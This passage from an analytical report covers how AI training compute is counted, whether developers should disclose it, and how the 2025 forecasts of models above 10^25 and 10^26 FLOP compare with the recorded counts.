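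The choice between the recital's rule and Epoch AI's also affects when Microsoft first crossed 10^24 FLOP. Its only earlier model near that threshold, Megatron-Turing NLG, falls short if recomputation is excluded. In that case, Microsoft first crossed the threshold in December 2024 under the recital's rule, but probably not until August 2025, with MAI-1-preview, under Epoch AI's.

Phi-4 is unusual for its large share of synthetic text, but the small models in *It's All Training* (2026) are a more extreme case. The paper reports 10,804 chip-hours for generating data and 4,936 for training, including development runs, so counting both would roughly triple the chip-time. The total would still omit the developers' calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran on hardware they had no access to.

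Most definitions of training compute include reinforcement learning, but not all developers count it. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) compares the compute of several small language models and leaves reinforcement learning out of the total for its own model. Its figures for the other models cover different stages of training, and one covers only a single late stage. *Thomson* (2026), on another family of models, counts more than most reports do. Its developers followed the European Commission's guidelines and also counted the compute of 32 chips that ran a judge model throughout each stage of reinforcement learning.

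DeepMind's place as the first organization above 10^23 FLOP depends on a similar choice, whether to count the search that generated AlphaGo Zero's training data. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and that training on the resulting position took 10^11. Over 29 million games of 211 moves, the search comes to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP and the training to 6 × 10^20. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because the positions were useful mainly to the program that generated them. Without the search, AlphaGo Zero's total would be less than 1% of the threshold.

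**Distillation.** A student model can learn by matching a larger teacher's predictions for each token. Training the student takes 6 operations per parameter per token, and running the teacher takes 2. If the teacher is ten times as large and processes all the same text, it does 20 operations for every 6 of the student's. Including the teacher's operations raises the total from 6 to 26, so a student trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would come to 1.3 × 10^25. Adding the teacher's training would raise it further, but would count the same training run again for every student.

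Erben and colleagues also consider a developer that joins ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one mixture-of-experts model. The combined model counts as 10^26 FLOP if the ten are added together, but as 10^25 if only the largest is counted. They prefer to count only the largest by default, arguing that joining models adds much less capability than the sum suggests, though they admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

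Developers increasingly continue training an existing model instead of starting again. Nesov guesses in backslashN's thread that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on a model and then 2 × 10^25 on each of two updates. The second update brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, although no single run reached the 10^26 threshold. Because the developer did all the training itself, it should count as having crossed the threshold on the date of the second update. A count limited to new training runs, like the one on Epoch AI's page about model counts, might never include it.

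**Low-precision arithmetic.** Counting 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally is simple, but the choice of format matters more on newer chips. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, while older chips are twice as fast. A Rubin cluster that performs 10^26 operations in 8-bit would perform only 2.3 × 10^25 in 16-bit in the same time at the same utilization. Erben and colleagues still favour counting them equally, on the grounds that number format has little effect on a model's capability for a given number of operations, but their evidence compares 32-bit with 16-bit.

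For models that replace most multiplication with 1-bit operations, they suggest lowering the multiplier in the direct estimate from 6 to as little as 0.16. The estimate for a model with the size and training data of Llama 3.1-405B would then fall from 3.8 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. But they derived the 0.16 from energy use, so it reflects how much energy the operations use more than how many there are.

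Combining a direct estimate with a hardware estimate helps reduce measurement error, but it can also move a model across a threshold. Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models with enough data, and they recommend taking the geometric mean of the two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a direct estimate of 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If its hardware estimate were 1.4 times higher, the mean would be 1.1 × 10^25, and DeepSeek would be added to the count of organizations above 10^25 FLOP.

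### Whether companies should publish the figures

Bachler and his co-authors want governments to require companies to publish each model's training compute, mainly to find out what drives AI progress. If progress comes mostly from more compute, chip factories, power supplies and construction times could slow it down, but if it comes mostly from better methods, few such limits apply and governments may have little time to react. They also argue that publishing the numbers would be easy because companies already track them. Ritchie thinks companies could do it the same day.

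IT之家 reported that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave competition as the usual reason laboratories keep these figures private, but thought the issue had become too important for silence. A similar concern limited what METR, an outside evaluator, could publish in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after a much closer look at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it was confidential and might help rivals speed up their own work.

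Publishing a model's total training compute reveals much less than publishing its training method, and doesn't show how the developer divided compute between model size and data. The total could still help a rival, especially alongside a published loss curve, because together they would show how efficient the developer's methods are and so how much the rival could gain by discovering them. This is a real drawback of publishing the total, but a weak argument against a more limited disclosure. To settle the counts of organizations, a company would only have to state which thresholds each model exceeded. Anthropic nearly did this in December 2026, but it did not name the models.

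The other objection is that developers' figures would not be comparable. Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's article, commented that companies would calculate FLOP in different ways, and that operations on different chips are not worth the same. The examples above support him, but most of those differences are between 25% and a factor of about four, while a Speculative estimate can be off by a factor of 30. An inconsistently defined figure would still be a large improvement on no figure, as long as the developer stated which stages it included and which number format it used.

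Developers can already do this. The *Thomson* report breaks compute down by training stage and gives the number of chips, time and utilization for each. Its figures for the large model depend partly on utilization measured on the small one, so even a developer's own total can be an estimate. Erben and colleagues suggest letting companies skip detailed tracking of minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total. That would keep the work manageable, but 20% is enough to change whether a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro counts as above a threshold.

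A common definition might take longer to agree on. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write one for limits on the compute companies spend making AI more capable. They preferred to include too much rather than too little, and wanted a definition that would hold up even if companies relabelled their work to avoid the limit. Erben and colleagues also include by default, partly so that new training methods don't force constant revision. Neither proposal would stop disputes over borderline cases, but a public breakdown would let readers apply their own rule.

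Voluntary disclosure may not be enough. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, found that training compute was among the subjects companies were least open about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New criteria and newly scored companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, may explain part of the drop.

OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" when he released Anthropic's two weeks later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how the company divides its compute among uses. But each company chose what to measure, and neither publication gives the training compute of a named model.

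A company that publishes this information alone helps its rivals and learns nothing in return. A legal requirement would avoid this problem with voluntary disclosure by making all the companies publish the same information at once.

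## The 2025 forecasts of model counts and what has happened since

In spring 2025, two teams forecast how many models, but not how many organizations, would pass 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, but the known estimates show only two to four. Forecasts for later dates mostly can't be checked, because almost no model from 2026 has a compute estimate.

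### Kumar and Manning's forecast

The researchers Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025, with these totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median number of models | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The 2025 forecasts combine past models from 2017 to 2023, taken from Epoch AI's notable models dataset, with simulated releases from 2024 onwards. The simulation for each year starts with a projection of the total compute that all developers will use for training, and divides that total among models according to the historical distribution of model sizes. The forecast for each threshold is the number of models above it.

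For example, suppose developers use 10^27 FLOP for training in one year, and models using between 1% and 10% of the yearly total have usually accounted for 30% of it, averaging 3% each. That makes ten models, all between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If the total quadruples the next year and the proportions stay the same, the next ten will be between 4 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so some of them will pass 10^26.

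The number of new models above a fixed threshold therefore rises every year in the forecast. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models above it each year from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any growth. A regulator using such a threshold would have a steady workload, but a developer could not know far in advance whether the rules would apply to its model, because that would depend on what its competitors trained.

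### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI published its forecast a month later, with a median scenario that continues past trends and two more extreme ones. These are the cumulative numbers of notable models above 10^26 FLOP:

| Start of year | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | – | 10 | – |
| 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 2028 | – | 80 | – |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Three of the forecast's six inputs determine the size of the largest training run: spending on hardware, computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, spending on hardware grows about threefold a year, speed per dollar 1.3-fold, and the length of the run 1.13-fold. Together, these increase compute about 4.4-fold a year, close to the 4.6-fold growth that Epoch AI assumes.

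The stated spending figures imply slower growth. Spending on the largest cluster rises from about $3 billion in early 2025 to $200 billion by 2030. That is only 2.3-fold a year, and would make compute grow about 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI first used roughly $300 billion for 2030 but lowered it because training all the projected models would have taken too much electricity.

The other three inputs are the number of notable models each year, the number that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and the historical distribution of model sizes. The median scenario has 162 notable models in 2030, 11 of which use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. A simulation then draws each year's models from the distribution and counts those above each threshold.

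The conservative scenario assumes that spending on a single cluster levels off at $30 billion and that only three models a year come near the largest training run in compute. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 and 56 models come near the largest run.

Epoch AI tested the method by forecasting the number of new models in 2024 from older data. Across four high thresholds, the forecasts were off by an average of 5 models with data up to 2022 and 8.5 with data up to 2019. Those results are reasonable, but the test used the trend in training compute directly, so it did not check the assumptions about money and hardware.

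### Where the methods differ

Kumar and Manning start from the total compute available, which limits how many large models can exist. Epoch AI starts from the largest training run and projects the number of models separately, then checks whether the total compute is affordable.

The two forecasts also disagree about how many models will come close to the largest run in compute. Epoch AI's median scenario implies that about 6 to 9 models a year from 2025 to 2028 will use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, roughly half of Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16. Yet Epoch AI projects 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2028, about as many as Kumar and Manning's median a year later (81). Epoch AI's forecast must therefore have a faster-growing largest run, more models in the middle of the range, or both.

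Both forecasts use the notable models dataset, so they share its gaps. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. The dataset could similarly miss many models above 10^25 FLOP as the largest models move further beyond that threshold. The true number above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 could therefore be well above either forecast, and this would not show that the method was wrong.

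### What the record allows

| Forecast | Projected | Recorded | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: above 10^26, start of 2026 | 10 | 2 to 4 | Possible, but some models have no estimate |
| Epoch AI: above 10^26, start of 2027 | 30 | Unknown | Not possible |
| Kumar and Manning: above 10^25, end of 2028 | 165 | 33 by June 2025 | Pace only |
| Kumar and Manning: above 10^26, end of 2028 | 81 | 2 to 4 by the end of 2025 | Pace only |

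Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 are the two firm cases above 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Claude Opus 4 was about as likely to be below the threshold as above it. Grok 4 was above it but may not count separately, because Epoch AI's forecast counts only new training runs. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model under this rule, and so do Grok-3 and Grok 4 if xAI made Grok 4 by training Grok-3 further.

Even four models would be less than half of the ten projected, but an error of six is close to the average error in Epoch AI's two-year test. Models without a compute estimate, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, could account for some of the difference. However, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that Epoch AI thought GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5.

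There is almost no data yet to compare with the forecast for 2026. The forecast covers models whose compute outsiders can estimate and assumes their number grows by 18% a year. If developers disclose less, the recorded count will fall short even if they train as many large models as projected. The total number of notable models is a better-documented input, and its forecast was fairly accurate. Epoch AI extrapolated 88 for 2025, and the AI Index later counted 95, though the 88 excludes further-trained versions of the same model and the 95 may include them.

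The record of models trained above 10^25 FLOP is good until June 2025 and then stops. Epoch AI's page still lists 33 such models, although the database it describes has grown to over 3,700 models. Four of the 33 were released in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. The monthly average was 1.4 in 2024, somewhat fewer than the "roughly two" Epoch AI gave for that year, and two in the first half of 2025.

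If developers kept releasing two models a month, the total would reach 117 by the end of 2028. That is within Kumar and Manning's interval but well below their median of 165, which would require about three a month. The median is still plausible because the pace was rising, as they predicted. Their forecast for 10^26 FLOP looks harder to meet. Even its low end, 45 models, would require about 14 new models a year from 2026 to 2028, and at most four models with a compute estimate passed that threshold in 2025.

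Counts above the moving threshold cannot settle which team was right about the number of models near the largest training run. In the first half of 2025, a tenth of the largest run was about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Four finished models have estimates above that: Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Five others on the list have no compute estimate. The yearly rate was therefore between 8 and 18 models, which is compatible with Kumar and Manning's number and only slightly above Epoch AI's.

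### What smaller training runs do to the projection

The largest training runs seem to have grown more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. At Epoch AI's prices, $3 billion buys about 90,000 H100s. Running them for 100 days at half their 16-bit peak speed gives 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 3. If the largest run grew 3.4 to 4.6 times a year from there, it would reach between 4 and 8 × 10^27 FLOP by the start of 2027. In September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs may exist, but none has a published estimate.

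The median scenario has models above 10^27 FLOP appearing in 2026, about a year after the first ones above 10^26. By late 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI had lowered his expectations, and he told Transformer that he did not expect a new pre-training run above 10^27 FLOP until 2027. He estimated that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had started 2025 with about 500,000, which it also needed for experiments and for serving customers. Developers had also found that reasoning training improved their models with much less compute.

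Lack of money does not explain the smaller runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. That is at least as fast as the forecast assumed for the largest cluster, though the spending covers more than training runs. Anthropic still kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, IT之家 reported. Epoch AI left algorithmic progress out of its forecast, citing little evidence of how it affects investment.

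If every run were four times smaller than projected, the factor by which Nesov cut his estimate for Claude Opus 4, the projection would be delayed by about a year, because compute takes about that long to grow fourfold at the assumed growth rates. The median for the start of 2027 would fall from 30 models to about 10, the same as in the conservative scenario. The figure for the start of 2030 would fall from 235 to roughly 150.

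A lasting plateau would make a much bigger difference. If the largest run stayed at 10^27 FLOP, only models with more than a tenth of its compute would pass 10^26. The median scenario has about 7 such models in 2026, rising to 10 in 2029. Adding the models from those four years to the four from 2025 gives about 40 by the start of 2030, less than a fifth of the projection.

Smaller runs affect the forecast for 10^25 FLOP much less, and could even raise it. A developer that uses the same compute for four runs of 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of one of 2 × 10^26 adds four models above 10^25 rather than one, but none above 10^26. Anthropic may be an example, since according to IT之家 it expects a lower regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP to bring more Claude models under the rules.

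Continued training complicates both counts. In backslashN's thread, Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 5.0 may have been an earlier stage of the same training as Opus 5.5, though outsiders can't check this. If the guess is right, the two would count as one model in Epoch AI's forecast.

### Why model counts do not give organization counts

The number of models above a threshold can grow faster than the number of organizations, because a developer can add a new model every few months but is counted only once. In mid-2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had 19 of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and nine other organizations had the other 14. The 12 organizations averaged 2.75 models each.

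It is tempting to divide a forecast by that average. Kumar and Manning's 165 models would then come from 60 organizations. But the ratio changes quickly, and the answer changes with it:

| Date | Models above 10^25 | Organizations | Models per organization | Organizations implied by 165 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 | 124 |
| End of 2024 | 21 | 11 | 1.9 | 86 |
| June 2025 | 33 | 12 | 2.75 | 60 |

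Applying the ratio of organizations to models from the end of 2023 would have given 25 organizations by the time there were 33 models, about twice the real number. An estimate based on the June 2025 ratio could also be too high. In the first half of 2025, there were 12 new models but only one new organization. If that rate continued, there would be only 23 organizations by the time there were 165 models.

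The ratio could also fall. Faster chips make 10^25 FLOP cheaper every year, and several Chinese developers have trained models just below that threshold. DeepSeek could cross it with a run only slightly larger than its last one, which would add one model and one organization to the count. Many such entrants would lower the ratio even if the largest developers kept releasing models at the same rate.

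The same division is clearly doubtful at 10^26 FLOP. Dividing Epoch AI's forecast of 30 models for the start of 2027 by 2.75 gives 11 organizations, but the count in December 2026 is between two and five. If five organizations trained all 30 models, they would average six each, which is possible for companies that release several models a year.

Forecasting how many organizations will pass a threshold would require looking at each developer's compute, how close its largest model is to the threshold, and whether it has any reason to train a bigger one. Epoch AI named forecasting the number of developers as a priority for future work. The past rate of new crossings is hard to extrapolate, since eight organizations first crossed 10^25 FLOP in 2024 but only one did in the first half of 2025.
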